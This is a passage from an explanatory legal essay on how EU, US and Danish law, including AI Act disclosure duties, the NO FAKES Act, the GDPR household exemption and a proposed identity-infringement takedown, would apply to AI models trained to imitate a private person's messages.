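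Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Whether this helps Ben depends on what "interact directly" means. If Ana's assistant drafts a reply and she presses Send, it has interacted only with her. If she lets it answer Ben by itself, it is interacting with him, and there is a good argument that its provider must let him know, which a notice in Ana's settings would not do.

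Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anthropic and OpenAI use watermarks to meet this duty. It does not cover help with standard editing and will rarely apply to a message as short as Ana's. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a compliance deadline of February 2027 for systems that were already on the market.

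Deployers, the people or organisations that use a system, have two further duties. They must disclose deepfakes, which under the Act do not include text. They must also disclose generated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This second rule is narrower than Iofinova and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a ban on imitating somebody's style in such texts. A newspaper may publish a generated column in a politician's style without the politician's agreement if it says that a machine wrote it.

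The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so Ana has no duty under the Act to tell Ben about her assistant. Any duty lies with the company that makes it. A company that violates Article 50 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. That risk will not deter a thief, but it may well persuade OpenAI to add a notice.

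### Rights in a voice or a face

The NO FAKES Act would give every American a federal right over digital copies of themselves. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) states its purpose as protecting intellectual property rights in "the voice and visual likeness of individuals". Even a text message that imitates Ana well contains neither her voice nor her visual likeness.

Senator Blackburn's office explains in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* that the bill would make people and companies liable for distributing an unauthorised replica of someone's voice or face, and platforms liable for hosting one if they know the person did not authorise it. The bill excludes some replicas to protect free speech and exempts libraries, archives and research institutions. It would also override future state laws on digital replicas. The revised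 version adds a counter-notice that lets people object when a platform removes their material.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to Donaldson (2026). Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators raised free-speech concerns but believed they could resolve them before the full Senate voted.

They didn't manage it in time. On September 30, Marsha Blackburn, the bill's Republican sponsor, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He asked whether it might apply to satire from sites like The Onion, or to the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn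 replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams. Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Blackburn's point about scams is true of cloned voices, but an impostor who can send either a voice message or a text would have one more reason to send the text.

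Denmark has tried a similar approach through copyright law. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes a proposal with one part for performers and one for everybody, both of which require the consent of the person imitated. The general part, a new section 73a, covers realistic digital imitations of physical characteristics such as appearance and voice, and its protection lasts until 50 years after the person's death, according to Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self*. It probably does not cover imitations of a person's writing style, which is hardly a physical characteristic.

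The section also applies only if somebody makes the imitation available to the public. A cloned voice message sent only to Ben would probably fall outside it, so the proposal does little against private fraud. It is better suited to a faked video that thousands of people watch.

Denmark's draft copyright rules on deepfakes were to take effect on 1 July 2026. A month earlier, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), still described them as a draft, on which the Commission had commented in February.

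The legal scholars Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) argue in *Copyright or personality rights?* that copyright is the wrong tool. They support the aim but call the proposal fundamentally flawed, both in its concepts and in its purpose. Copyright rewards people for creating works, and a person's face is not a work she created. Personality rights might also suit Ana better. A right that protects a person's identity could in principle cover her name and words falsely attributed to her, without requiring anyone to decide whether her texting style is a work.

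### The household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more easily to text, because it covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In the Nowak case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data. Ana's messages are her personal data, and those Ben sent her contain a good deal of his.

But the GDPR does not apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, Ana would need a legal basis to keep an address book. The exemption covers private correspondence, so she can search her old messages, and very likely train a model on them for her own use, without asking Ben. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that the exemption puts such activity outside the regulation but does not give permission for it. Ana would still owe Ben confidentiality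 if, for instance, she were his lawyer.

The exemption ends in several places.

- **At the company.** It protects Ana, not the business that supplies the means. If she uses a commercial assistant, its provider has to comply with the GDPR for the data it processes, including Ben's messages.
- **At publication.** In the Lindqvist case of 2003, a Swedish church volunteer had put details about her colleagues on a website, including one woman's injured foot. The court held that this was not a household activity, because anyone on the internet could read it. If Ana published a chatbot trained on her family chats, the same reasoning would probably apply.
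- **At work.** If she is self-employed and her model answers clients, the use is no longer purely personal.
- **At research.** Wellyanto and colleagues doubt that the exemption would cover a research project like theirs, even though the archive belonged to one of them.

The exemption can also protect the wrong person. If a former boyfriend trains a model on the messages Ana once sent him and chats with it alone at home, the GDPR may not apply. Once he uses the model to write to her friends, the activity is much harder to call purely personal, but a court would have to decide.

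Where the regulation does apply, Ben can ask a company what it holds about him and, under certain conditions, have it deleted. The company can easily delete a message from an archive, but removing the message's influence from the weights of a trained model is hard. A company might argue that the weights contain no personal data, but in December 2024 the European data-protection authorities rejected that argument for models built to imitate a particular person, such as a model trained on recordings of somebody's voice. A personal model trained on her messages seems similar enough for the same conclusion to apply.

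### A takedown notice for personal models

Wellyanto and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which would let people file claims of "identity infringement" to have unauthorised clones of themselves removed. Copyright owners can already file similar claims against infringing material under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.

Under the DMCA, a copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the copy, and declares in good faith that the use is unauthorised. A host that removes the copy quickly does not have to pay damages. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court. Because the host does not have to decide who is right, the system can handle very large numbers of claims at low cost.

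If a former boyfriend put a chatbot called "Ana" on a public site, Ana could write to the site without needing a lawyer or the operator's real name. Faster deadlines are also possible. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* cites the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's report.

However, a notice has to go to a host. It therefore works against a public chatbot, a profile, or a model on a model-sharing site, but not against a model on a thief's laptop, where the thief is the host. Even 48 hours is too long if Ben sends the money within ten minutes. The proposal would thus help people in Vanniall's or Marjorie's position most and the targets of fraud least.

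A clone is harder to define than a copied film, because a copyright owner can compare the film with the copy. A chatbot with Ana's name and photo is an easy case. It is harder if somebody removes the name and Ana recognises herself in the way the chatbot writes. The style tests described earlier need long texts and make mistakes, and many people text like Ana. A rule that covered style alone would let people claim a way of writing that they share with thousands of others.

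A broad rule would most obviously harm satire and journalism. DeepDrumpf deliberately imitated a presidential candidate without his consent. A newsroom might build a searchable chatbot from a minister's speeches, or from leaked emails that the minister would want removed. Under the DMCA's timetable, a wrongful takedown notice can do damage even if it eventually fails. If the maker of a satirical bot had sent a counter-notice on October 21, 2026, the host would have had to wait until at least November 4, the day after the US midterm elections, to restore the bot.

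An exception for parody helps only if someone applies it before removing the imitation. The Danish draft exempts caricature, satire and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger another person's rights or interests. A court can weigh whether that limit applies, but a moderator with a few minutes for each case will be tempted to remove the bot, because the host risks damages for leaving an unlawful clone online and usually risks nothing for removing a lawful one.

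Impostors could also misuse the procedure. Someone who can pass as Ana can file a notice in her name and have her real profile or her own labelled assistant taken down. Asking for an identity document makes this harder, but it also requires victims to give one to the site that hosts the clone.

A narrower version would avoid much of this. It could cover models that use a private person's name or were built from her private messages, and leave openly labelled satire of public figures to the courts. The host could immediately suspend an unlabelled bot that poses as the real person, because adding a label would fix most of the harm from a wrongful suspension. If the bot is labelled, the host could hear from the operator first. People who knowingly file false claims should have to pay for the damage, as they already do under the DMCA, at least in principle. Ana would still have to learn that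 the model exists before she could report it.
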